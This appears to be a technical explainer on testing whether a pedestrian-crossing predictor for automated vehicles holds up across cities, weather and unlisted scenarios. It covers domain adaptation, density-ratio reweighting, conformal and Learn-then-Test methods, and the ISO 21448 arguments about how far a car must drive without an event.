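A predictor's performance can drop between PIE and JAAD for many reasons. The pedestrians differ in pixel height, lighting and occlusion. The annotators also followed different rules. In PIE they labelled everyone close enough to the road, so about 28% of the pedestrians cross, compared with 62% in the behavioural subset of JAAD. Some of the drop may therefore come from the annotators' choices rather than from conditions on the road.

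A change of camera can require a different model. *PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) describes two variants of a predictor for different camera set-ups, one of which joins the views of three cameras that overlap by about 11%. If the company's European cars carried three cameras and its Toronto cars carried one, the company would be testing a new predictor as well as a new place.

*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that shows how much harder prediction can be in one place than in another. It covers about 5,000 pedestrians filmed by day and night in dense Indian traffic. Drivers there seldom yield, even at crosswalks, and pedestrians often pause or turn back after they have started to cross.

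PCPA, the model from the usual benchmark, reached an AUC of 0.71 on IDD-PeD, compared with 0.86 on PIE and 0.79 on JAAD. MaskPCPA, a later related model that did at least as well on PIE and JAAD, scored only 0.61 on IDD-PeD. Bokkasam and colleagues divided IDD-PeD into its own training and test sets, so the models had apparently learned from the same kind of traffic they were tested on. If so, the low scores mean that the task is harder on IDD-PeD even with local training, not that the models failed to transfer.

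The same dataset allows comparisons within one region, with the same annotators:

| Condition | PCPA's AUC without it | PCPA's AUC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Part of the pedestrian hidden | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Pedestrian and car react to each other | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Signal or crosswalk present | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Darkness had the largest effect. I3D fell from 0.65 by day to 0.51 at night, barely above chance. PCPA did worse where signals and crosswalks were present (last row), which is surprising because one would expect them to make people more predictable. A lack of road markings therefore can't be the whole reason for its low score in India. These comparisons separate causes better than comparisons between datasets do, though people out at night may also behave differently from people out by day.

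Virtual reality lets researchers study the effect of people alone by keeping the street the same. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment in which 60 participants in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo walked across the same virtual road. Cars came from both sides at 30 km/h with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them.

Participants in Japan were more cautious than those in Germany, with a median wait of 12.7 seconds against 9.5. Among participants who had already let more than five gaps pass, the average accepted gap was 5.4 to 5.8 seconds in Germany and 5.8 to 6.2 in Japan. When virtual pedestrians beside the participants crossed in a tight gap of four seconds, the median accepted gap fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds in Germany but stayed at 6.5 in Japan. These differences are a nearly pure form of concept shift, since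 people in the same situation act differently.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on data from Germany or Japan to predict which gap in traffic a pedestrian would accept, then tested them on the other country's data. Small neural networks had the lowest errors. In both countries, they relied on the number of gaps the pedestrian had let pass, the largest of those gaps and the waiting time. The linear model depended more on the far lane in Germany and on the near lane in Japan, so it transferred less well between the countries.

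The result is encouraging, but the test was mild. The accepted gaps differed by about 0.4 seconds between the two countries, while the models were typically wrong by a full second even in the country they were trained on, so a change of country could add only a modest error. The models also received exact measurements of traffic, whereas a crossing predictor has to work from images. They predicted which gap a person would take, not whether someone would step out in the next two seconds.

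Simulated pedestrians could extend such experiments. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a software pedestrian that hesitates, runs or steps back depending on the traffic and can be fine-tuned to local norms. The company could put pedestrians tuned to two cities on the same simulated street, filmed by the same simulated camera, and compare how many crossings its predictor misses in each case. The result would depend on how accurate the tuning is, and the company would still need observations of real people in the new city to do that tuning.

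### Ways to close the gap

Labelling crossings in a new city is expensive, while unlabelled video is cheap. Domain-adversarial training tries to make use of the cheap kind. It adds a second classifier to the model, which tries to tell from the model's internal features whether a clip comes from Toronto or the new city. Training then adjusts the features to help the crossing classifier and to confuse the city classifier:

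minimise (crossing error − λ × city error),

where λ sets how much weight the second goal gets. If the features no longer reveal the city, a crossing classifier trained on Toronto labels has a better chance of working in both places.

Matching the overall features of video from two cities suits covariate shift, such as wet tarmac or a different lens, but it can't correct for concept shift, because the model can't learn from unlabelled video which cues lead to a crossing. It can also do harm if the share of pedestrians who cross differs between the cities, because it may align the features of non-crossers in one city with those of crossers in the other.

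The scores of ADAPT, one of the high-scoring models of 2026, can't show whether adaptation works, because Rahman and colleagues trained and tested it on JAAD and PIE separately. The model's name includes the words "domain-aware", and Rahman and colleagues credit part of its accuracy to gradient reversal, the usual way of training against a city classifier. But neither the description of the model nor its training loss includes gradient reversal.

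Pretraining on large and varied data is another possible remedy. Gesnouin and colleagues compared I3D with and without pretraining on Sports1M, a large collection of sports videos. Pretraining raised its AUC on PIE from 0.55 to 0.72 when the model had trained on PIE, and from 0.59 to 0.64 when averaged over three models. The pretrained model's AUC was 0.08 lower in the second test, while the AUC without pretraining was 0.04 higher. But the model without pretraining was close to guessing in the first test, so it had little room to fall.

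General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini are pretrained much more extensively and can predict crossings without any training on the task. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) tested two of them on 115 short night-time clips from Amsterdam, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. Five people with driving licences judged the same clips.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
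| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 35% | 53% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 62% | 66% |
| People, on average | 88% | 76% | 86% |

Only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed, so predicting that nobody would cross would have been 72% accurate. Gemini was less accurate than that, and ChatGPT was slightly more accurate. ChatGPT identified 21 of the 32 crossers, which is compatible with a true recall from about 47% to 81%. Its scores for single cities are even less reliable. It classified all 20 clips from Tokyo and 13 of the 20 from Buenos Aires correctly, but only four people crossed in the Tokyo clips.

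The human scores are the most useful part of the result because they show that the clips contain enough information to identify most pedestrians who cross in the dark. Bad light alone therefore does not explain the models' misses. The task was easier than the usual benchmark, though, because each clip ran up to the moment of crossing instead of stopping one to two seconds earlier.

*NightSteps* can't show whether large pretrained models narrow the gap between places. Takken and You tested no specialised crossing predictor on the clips and had no matching daytime clips. The footage from five of the six cities also comes from public YouTube videos, which may have been in the models' training data. A company that wants to use such a model should test it on its own unpublished recordings, since it can't otherwise be sure that the place is new to the model.

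### How many cities are enough

A cross-dataset test is better at refuting a claim that a predictor generalizes than at supporting one. Gesnouin and colleagues needed only two sources to show that a good score on data from the training source doesn't automatically carry over to another. Good scores on both would have proved much less about performance on a third.

In a test of whether the predictor will work in the next city, the independent unit is the city. If the company picks cities at random from its market and counts a city as a failure when the predictor exceeds its error limit there, the zero-failure formula for pedestrians also applies to cities.

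| Cities tested, with no failures | Share of cities in which the predictor could still fail, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Each city in the table needs its own full test. Testing against the limit of one miss in 5,000 takes about 15,000 crossers per city, so 29 cities would need about 435,000. Researchers also choose cities for convenience, not at random, so even these weak bounds don't apply to the published datasets.

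The company in the example has a smaller problem. It knows which city it is entering and can record there before selling any cars, so it does not need to infer anything about cities in general. If it records only for three dry weeks in June, however, its tests will cover the new city's people and streets but not wet evenings in November.

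## Deciding whether a result from one condition holds in another

Suppose the company's June recordings contain 15,000 crossers and the predictor misses none of them. The zero-failure bound then gives 95% confidence that the miss rate in June conditions is at most one in 5,000. The bound doesn't extend to wet November evenings, because the June result would be just as likely if the November miss rate were three in ten as if it were one in 10,000.

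More elaborate guarantees fail for the same reason. Many depend on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the average of the population it came from. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the inequality doesn't hold when the sample comes from one domain and the claim is about another.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured such a loss on noise data from aircraft wing sections. They used conformal prediction, which gives a range meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability, here 90%. The ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time on test data like the calibration data. This fell to 82.2% when they drew the test data so that some kinds of wing section came up more often, although the relation between a wing's shape and its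 noise was the same.

### A bound on the error in a new city

Some theory does connect the two populations. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for every model in a chosen class, such as all networks of one design:

error in the new city ≤ error in Toronto + ½*d* + λ.

The divergence *d* measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two cities. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree in Toronto and how often they disagree in the new city. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two cities that any single model in the class can reach.

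The proof takes three steps. Let *h* be the company's model and *g* the model with that smallest total error.

1. In the new city, the error of *h* is at most the error of *g* plus the rate at which the two models disagree.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most ½*d* higher than in Toronto.
3. In Toronto, the rate of disagreement is at most the error of *h* plus the error of *g*.

Adding these up gives the Toronto error of *h*, ½*d*, and the errors of *g* in both cities, which together are λ.

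The company can measure the first term on its labelled Toronto data. It can estimate the divergence from unlabelled video by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. Ben-David and colleagues show that this kind of divergence is larger when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. But the company can't measure λ without labels from the new city. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a similar term in such bounds generally, and notes that estimating it usually requires some labelled data from the new domain.

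An example with invented numbers shows how local customs affect λ. Suppose 5% of pedestrians in each city walk up to a marked crossing without slowing, and the inputs give no further clue to what they will do. In Toronto 90% of them cross, but in the new city, where drivers rarely stop, only 30% do. A model that predicts they will all cross is wrong for 10% of them in Toronto and 70% in the new city, a total of 80%. Predicting that they will all stay gives errors of 90% and 30%, a total of 120%. Even with the better prediction, this group alone adds 0.8 × 5%, or 0.04, to λ.

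To find the 30%, somebody has to check what each person in the local video did next, which the recording usually shows a few seconds later. But once the company has labelled the video this way, it can measure the predictor's error in the new city directly, without the bound.

The bound is also far too loose for a limit of 0.0002. The full version adds an allowance for estimating *d* from a finite sample, which grows with the flexibility of the class of models, usually measured by its VC dimension. For a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10, and a million unlabelled examples from each city, the allowance alone is about 0.07 at 95% confidence, and neural networks are much more flexible. The bound also counts missed crossings and false alarms together, whereas the company has a separate limit for each.

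Ben-David and colleagues had in mind tasks such as spam filtering, where users mostly agree on what counts as spam, so a good joint model probably exists. A company can use their bound to understand why a predictor might fail in a new city, but not to certify that it won't fail.

### Reweighting the old data

If the same kinds of encounter occur in both cities but in different proportions, the company can give each Toronto test case a weight that corrects the proportions. The weight is the density ratio,

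*w*(*x*) = probability of input *x* in the new city ÷ probability of input *x* in Toronto.

Suppose only the weather changes. The company has tested 10,000 crossings in Toronto, 1% of them in rain, and it expects 20% of crossings in the new city to take place in rain.

| | Test crossings | Misses | Share in Toronto | Share in new city | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,900 | 1 | 99% | 80% | 0.81 |
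| Rain | 100 | 3 | 1% | 20% | 20 |

The unweighted miss rate is 4 in 10,000, or 0.0004. The weighted rate is (1 × 0.81 + 3 × 20) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.006. This estimate is unstable, because one more or one fewer rainy miss changes it by 0.002, ten times the company's limit. A common rule of thumb divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that rule, the 10,000 weighted crossings are about as informative as 2,150 unweighted ones. If the Toronto data contained no rain at all, the weight for rain would be infinite and there would be no rainy crossings to apply it to.

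When Tibshirani and colleagues weighted their data by the true ratio, the share of ranges that contained the true value rose from 82.2% to 90.8%. The share was about the same, 91.0%, when they estimated the ratio with a classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability *p* of being new, the input's weight is proportional to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

However, their data had only five input variables, and even then one kind of classifier was completely certain in about 2% of cases. This made the weight infinite, so they had to cap the classifier's probabilities. With street video this would happen far more often, because a classifier can tell Toronto from a European city by the shop signs. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, warn that estimating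 the ratio can be prohibitive for images. A company would do better to weight by a few recorded conditions, such as rain and darkness, but it would then have to assume that nothing else relevant differs between the cities.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that either certifies that a model answers at least a required share of questions and gets few of those answers wrong, or issues no certificate. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued 583 certificates when it had the true weights and 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certificates was false. The paper also proves that if only the weights' maximum is known, no procedure can succeed in every case, however large the sample.

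### Why customs break the reweighting

Reweighting assumes that only the inputs change, as in covariate shift, but local customs can also change what the same cues predict. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (Pelé, Bellut and colleagues, 2017) analysed 5,445 crossings filmed at sites with traffic lights. In Strasbourg 41.9% of pedestrians crossed against the light, compared with 2.1% in Nagoya. These are shares of crossings, so they don't give the probability that a person waiting at a red light will step out, which also depends on traffic and on how long the light stays red. But with a difference this large, that probability is unlikely to be the same in both cities.

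Suppose a predictor trained in Nagoya gives a person waiting at a red light a crossing probability of 0.02. That may be far too low in Strasbourg. Giving the Nagoya cases more weight can't reveal such an error, because nearly all the people in them stayed on the kerb.

A change of country can also make one prediction less accurate while barely affecting another. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on existing data from the virtual-reality experiment in Germany and Japan. A network trained on the Japanese data predicted with 94.3% accuracy whether participants in Japan would use a zebra crossing, compared with 90.9% for one trained on the German data. Predictions of the size of the gap in traffic that these participants accepted had an average error of 1.04 seconds with the Japanese training data and 1.05 seconds with the German data.

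In principle, weights can also correct for differences in customs. The general weight in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) is a ratio of joint probabilities of inputs and outcomes, but computing it requires recorded outcomes from the new city. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) instead assumes a limit on how much the relation between input and outcome has changed, and builds prediction intervals that remain valid up to that limit. A company would still need to record what people in the new city do to justify the limit it chose.

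### Learn then Test and the applicability test

Once the company has labelled data from the new condition, it can test there directly. Patel and Jung developed such a test for ISO 21448. They point out that the standard's example of a statistical argument, in Clause C.6.3.2, assumes one environment and leaves open whether the result holds in another.

They begin with a method for choosing a threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

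1. The tester fixes a list of candidate thresholds, an error limit α and an accepted probability of being wrong, δ, before looking at the data.
2. For each candidate, the tester assumes that the true error rate is above α and calculates a p-value, which limits the probability of a test result at least this good if the assumption is true.
3. Starting with the candidate most likely to be safe, the tester accepts candidates while the p-value is at most δ and stops at the first failure. The last accepted candidate becomes the threshold.

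Testing the candidates in a fixed order prevents the increased risk of a chance pass that usually comes with testing many of them. The tester can end up with an unsafe threshold only by accepting the first unsafe candidate in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution, as long as the data are independent draws from a single distribution. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method with density-ratio weights, so this version again requires that only the inputs change.

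Patel and Jung select a threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and use it unchanged in another, such as rain. They calculate a confidence interval for the error rate on separate test data from the second condition and compare the interval with the limit.

- **Applicable:** the whole interval is at or below the limit.
- **Not applicable:** the whole interval is above the limit.
- **Not determined:** the limit falls inside the interval.

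With δ at 5%, the probability of a wrong "applicable" or "not applicable" verdict is at most 2.5%. If even the safest candidate fails in the first condition, no threshold can be carried over to the second.

### Results for LiDAR car detectors

Patel and Jung trained two detectors to find cars using LiDAR, a sensor that scans the surroundings with laser pulses. They trained one on KITTI and the other on nuScenes, both public driving datasets. Each detector combines four networks and counts a detection only if at least three of them produce it. The system rejects a detection if its uncertainty is above the threshold. One measure of uncertainty is how much the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ, and the other is how low their confidence scores are for a car being there. The error rate to be limited is the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames.

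Patel and Jung fixed limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, plus 5% and 10% for exploration. They transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets with their detectors. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data. There were too few data for any threshold to pass at 0.1% or 0.01%.

There were 240 outcomes at the other limits. When each frame was counted as an independent trial, the test classified 168 of them as applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, the threshold based on position and size failed in all five divisions when transferred from nuScenes to KITTI. Some changes in distance also led to failures at 1%, but the change from clear weather to rain led to failures only at the exploratory limits.

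Because frames from one recording aren't independent, Patel and Jung also ran the test with whole recorded sequences as the samples. It then produced a verdict for only 5 of the 240 outcomes, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit. For a limit of 1%, the test needs at least 299 sequences to select a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation data contain 150 sequences, 24 of them in daytime rain, and the KITTI data contain 45. The 168 verdicts are therefore useful hints about what can go wrong, but their stated error probability doesn't hold.

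One of those hints concerns the AUC, which here measures how well the uncertainty score separates correct from wrong detections. The table shows four transfers in which a threshold failed, with counts in frames.

| Transfer | AUC | Share of wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
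| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the AUC rose slightly, but the error rate at a threshold chosen to meet the 10% limit went from 9% to 17%. The uncertainty score still separated correct from wrong detections as well as before, but there were more wrong detections and they were spread differently over the frames, neither of which affects the AUC. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

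The AUC was much higher on KITTI than on nuScenes, but a threshold set on nuScenes still failed on KITTI. Uncertainty values were generally lower on KITTI, so the threshold let through about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

Some thresholds passed because they rejected most car detections, including correct ones, which left few wrong detections. At the 1% limit, every carried-over threshold judged "applicable" kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. Patel and Jung therefore recommend reporting the share of correct detections kept and setting a second target for missed objects.

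### Applying the test to a crossing predictor

Patel and Jung's procedure also works for a crossing predictor, with a missed crossing as the error, although they didn't test one and a forecast differs from a detection, where the car being detected is either there or not. The company lists candidate thresholds for the crossing probability and starts with the lowest, at which its vehicle treats almost everyone as a crosser. It selects a threshold on dry-weather recordings, which must contain about 15,000 crossers for the limit of 0.0002, then applies it unchanged to rainy recordings.

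If the crossers are independent, some possible results in rain are as follows.

| Result in rain | 95% interval for the miss rate | Verdict | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,443 crossers, no misses | 0 to 0.0002 | Applicable | Keeps the threshold if false alarms are also within their limit |
| 2,000 crossers, 3 misses | 0.0003 to 0.0044 | Not applicable | Selects a lower threshold for rain, adds another safeguard or switches the function off in rain |
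| 2,000 crossers, no misses | 0 to 0.0018 | Not determined | Records more rainy crossings and treats rain as unverified until then |

Accepting the predictor in rain takes far more data than rejecting it. A predictor that missed one crosser in ten would probably reach three misses within the first few dozen rainy crossings. If the 2,000 crossers without a miss came from only 40 drives and the company counted drives rather than crossers, the upper end of the interval would be about 9%.

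The company also has to test whether false alarms in rain stay within their own limit. If it sets a different threshold for rain, the car must detect rain reliably, and errors in that detection count toward the accepted risk.

The AUC could also mislead the company, though not quite as it did in the LiDAR study. The miss rate is the share of crossers that the predictor misses, so it doesn't rise just because the proportion of pedestrians who cross changes. A general drop in the predicted probabilities does raise it. If rain halved every predicted crossing probability, the ranking of pedestrians and the AUC would stay the same, but more crossers would fall below the threshold.

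### The average over a mixture of conditions

A test on mixed recordings measures an average. Suppose the predictor misses 0.0001 of crossers in familiar conditions and 5% in an unfamiliar condition that accounts for 1% of encounters. Both rates are assumptions. The overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000099 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0006,

which is three times the limit of 0.0002. More than 80% of the misses come from 1% of the encounters. A test set that leaves out the unfamiliar condition would give a miss rate of 0.0001, half the limit. The overall rate also depends heavily on how common the unfamiliar condition is.

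| Share of unfamiliar encounters | Overall miss rate | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0006 | 3 |
| 3% | 0.0016 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.0051 | 25 |

The same predictor could therefore meet the limit over a dry summer and exceed it in November. Patel and Jung note that an average cannot exceed its highest component, so a threshold that meets the limit in every condition also meets it for any mixture of those conditions. This holds only if the encounters within each condition resemble the recorded ones. For example, test data recorded in drizzle don't show whether the predictor meets the limit in a cloudburst.

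Meeting the limit in every condition is a strict requirement. If the company knew that unfamiliar encounters would stay at 1% of all encounters, the predictor could miss about 1% of crossers in them and still have an acceptable average. Testing for that miss rate would take only about 300 crossers. But ISO 21448 also doesn't allow known scenarios to pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users, so an acceptable average may not be enough.

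### When to pool evidence

The company can decide with a few rules.

- It may pool recordings to estimate an average if they contain each condition in the proportion that its cars will meet, or if it measures each condition separately and combines the rates using known proportions. The result applies to that mixture only.
- It may reweight data from another place if people there behave the same way in the same situation, the old data contain enough of every relevant condition, and the weights come from a few recorded facts such as rain or darkness.
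- A condition needs its own test if it is on the Clause 7 list, if its share may grow, or if a miss is more likely to cause injury there, as on a wet road.
- A new country or different traffic rules call for labelled local recordings, because neither unlabelled video nor reweighting can show whether the same cues still lead to a crossing.
- A verdict of "not determined" is no reason to pool. It may mean only that the company recorded too few crossings to find the difference.

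If the safety argument depends on several verdicts together, the company has to divide the accepted error probability among them. With ten conditions, each test then needs about 30,000 crossers with no misses instead of about 18,400, for a total of about 300,000.

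## Estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has listed

Testing each condition separately covers only the conditions that somebody has listed. Clause 11 of ISO 21448 covers the rest. As Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise it, the developer has to demonstrate "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, which are the limits on risk set for the whole vehicle. Counting the unknown scenarios, even if it were possible, would not be enough to estimate this risk, because one common and severe scenario can contribute more risk than a thousand rare and mild ones.

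The company therefore has to look for unknown scenarios and also estimate the risk from those it doesn't find. These jobs conflict, because the search is meant to find missed crossings, but any that turn up during a statistical demonstration count against it. Once found, a hazardous scenario becomes a known one, and the company has to assess it and perhaps fix the problem. If the fix changes the software, the demonstration may have to start again.

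### Ways of looking

The company can look on the road or in simulation, and can sample at random or aim for trouble.

| Method | Can surface | Likely to miss | Shows how often it happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random road driving | Anything that happens in front of a test car, including things nobody would have thought of | Rare events | Yes, for the routes and seasons driven |
| Data from customers' cars | Rarer events, because many more cars are driving | Misses that trigger no recording | Yes, if the recordings are representative |
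| Simulation with sampled parameters | Unexpected combinations of listed parameters | Anything the simulator doesn't model | Only if the parameters vary as they do on the road |
| Adversarial search | Settings in which this particular car fails | Failures far from where the search started, and anything the simulator doesn't model | No |

Road driving depends least on assumptions about which scenarios will occur, but it is a slow way to find rare ones. A type of crossing that makes up 1 in 100,000 pedestrian crossings has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000.

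Customers' cars cover far more ground, but storage, bandwidth and privacy rules limit what they can send back. Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing a way to compress recorded drives by describing each vehicle's movements with short equations. Such equations could preserve a pedestrian's path but not a visual detail that confused the predictor, such as an umbrella.

The records also need to separate misses from false alarms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which only count total failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Salako and Muhammad also point out that an intervention can change the outcome needed to judge it. If the car brakes and the pedestrian then crosses, the recording doesn't show whether the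 pedestrian would have crossed anyway.

Simulation usually starts from a general scenario with ranges, such as a car travelling at 20 to 60 km/h and a pedestrian crossing at 2 to 6 km/h. Sampling from these ranges may reveal a bad combination of speeds, but it will never produce a skateboarder at 15 km/h. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) concludes that most ways of acquiring scenarios are unlikely to find those nobody has thought of, though they can make familiar ones more severe. Replaying recorded drives has a similar limit. According to *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022), some leading companies add random changes to their recordings because the originals lack variety.

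In an adversarial search, an algorithm repeatedly alters a simulated scenario to make the result worse. It might adjust a pedestrian's path and clothing until the predicted crossing probability is as low as possible just before the person steps out. This finds failures quickly, but if 300 of 1,000 such scenarios end in a miss, the miss rate on the road is not 30%. In principle, the company can correct for this by reweighting the scenarios, as it can with test data from another city. But reweighting requires knowing how common each scenario is on the road, and the company has no record of that for a scenario nobody had thought of.

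### A review of scenario generation

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviews whether existing scenario-generation techniques meet two requirements drawn from ISO 21448. The scenarios should cover the operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and they should help to reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. The review collected 892 articles published before 2023 and kept 159 that dealt with turning general scenarios into concrete test cases.

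They sorted the articles into five groups:

- **Data-driven** techniques, the largest group, derive scenarios from recordings. The results are realistic but depend heavily on what the recordings contain.
- **Optimisation** techniques search for hazardous behaviour, mostly by varying the movements of other road users.
- **Combinational** techniques systematically combine building blocks such as road layouts and weather. They explore more widely but don't aim for hazards.
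- **Expert-based** techniques rely on people's knowledge of traffic and don't scale to large numbers of scenarios.
- **Random** techniques were too rare for Birkemeyer and colleagues to assess.

Birkemeyer and colleagues found that none of the automated approaches included everything a real road might contain. The missing items included gravel, snow, motorbikes and a broken bulb in a traffic light. They recommend combining techniques and developing a measure of a test suite's quality that doesn't depend on the method used to generate it. ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no such measure.

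The first requirement is harsh because a reviewer can nearly always think of another missing item. Birkemeyer and colleagues accept that a technique can cover a limited operational design domain. The review also predates the newest generative models, which may produce more varied scenes. Still, the reviewers found the gaps by naming missing items, and nobody can check a generator for items that no one has thought of.

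### How far to drive without an event

The statistical part of the argument avoids naming scenarios altogether. The company drives a representative route and counts harmful events, whatever caused them.

Suppose it accepts one injury collision from missed crossings per 10 million km, as in the running example. If events occur independently at a constant rate *A* per kilometre, the probability of none in τ kilometres is e^(−*A*τ). As in the zero-failure test on crossers, a car at the limit may pass with a probability of at most α:

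e^(−*A*τ) ≤ α, which gives τ ≥ −ln(α) ÷ *A*.

For 95% confidence, −ln(α) is again about 3, so the company has to drive about 30 million km without an event. A hundred test cars averaging 20 km/h for eight hours every day would take about five years.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, Annex C.3 of ISO 21448 contains this formula, but the standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses 67%, which makes a large difference.

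| Confidence | Event-free distance for a limit of one per 10 million km |
|---|---|
| 67% | 11 million km |
| 95% | 30 million km |
| 99% | 46 million km |

Here too, a car has to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. A car twice as safe as the limit requires has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million km without an event, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If the company plans from the start to allow one event, the distance rises to 47 million km. It can't switch to this longer test after an event has happened.

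The same calculation made road testing look impractical for rarer events. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock estimated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. Demonstrating a rate 20% lower, with some deaths along the way, would take about 5 billion miles. They estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

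### When an event ends the test

Betschinske and colleagues trace the standard's formula to *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997), which is in the standard's bibliography. The bibliography also lists *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a RAND report separate from the mileage study.

Littlewood and Wright consider tests whose cases have the same statistical properties as real use. Developers of safety-critical software commonly have to remove every known fault, so if the software fails during the test, they must find and repair the cause. Littlewood and Wright ask how much failure-free operation to then require of the repaired software.

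If the company starts again from zero, it gives up credit for its earlier event-free driving, but it also disregards the failure, so the restart can require less further driving than keeping the full record. The Bayesian version of the formula, with a flat prior that treats every possible event rate as equally plausible before the test, gives the same 30 million km. Suppose an event occurs after 5 million km and the repair misses its cause. With one event on record, the company needs 47 million km in total, or another 42 million, whereas starting again would require only 30 million. Starting again is stricter only if the event came after more than about 17 million km.

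### Ways to shorten the distance

The simplest way is to count something more common than injuries. The running example allows 1,000 missed crossings for each injury, or one miss per 10,000 km, so the company could drive 30,000 km without a miss instead of 30 million km without an injury. At one crossing every 2 km, those 30,000 km would include 15,000 crossers, the same number as before.

This saving depends on the assumption that one miss in 1,000 injures somebody. The company can check that figure for known conditions, but it has no data for scenarios it hasn't discovered. If one miss in 50 caused an injury in those scenarios, the required distance would be 600,000 km. If the company estimates both the miss rate and the injury probability from data, it has to divide the accepted error probability between the two estimates.

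Prior evidence can also reduce the distance. ISO 21448 allows a developer to use knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes and similar systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a cautious way of doing this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor doesn't have to state how plausible every possible event rate is, only a probability θ that the true rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *g*. The method then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. It puts the remaining probability just above the accepted rate *A*, where event-free driving does least to rule out an unsafe car. For 95% confidence after a test without events, the distance is

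*n* ≥ ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (*A* − *g*).

With *A* at one event per 10 million km and a goal 100 times stricter, the results are as follows.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Event-free distance needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million km |
| 50% | 30 million km |
| 90% | 7.5 million km |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND figure of 275 million miles. The figure fell to 69 million miles with a prior confidence of 90% and rose to 476 million with a prior confidence of 10%.

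In the last row of the table, a company that is confident enough at the outset needs no test driving, which is dangerous because the safety argument then rests entirely on the source of that confidence. Zhao and colleagues have in mind cars with relatively simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. An independent emergency brake might qualify, but a learned crossing predictor would not. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning expert knowledge into a prior and recommend using a flat prior until such a method exists.

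A third shortcut is to estimate the collision rate from near misses. Suppose that in 100,000 km the company records 1,000 encounters in which the car comes within 1.5 seconds of hitting a pedestrian, 100 within 1.0 second and 10 within 0.5 seconds. The count falls tenfold with each half-second, so extending the pattern to zero suggests one collision per 100,000 km. Extreme value analysis, the statistical method for such problems, replaces this simple pattern with a probability distribution fitted to the most extreme observations. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies that used it to predict collision rates from ordinary driving. The predictions agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving than the event-free test, but they depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision.

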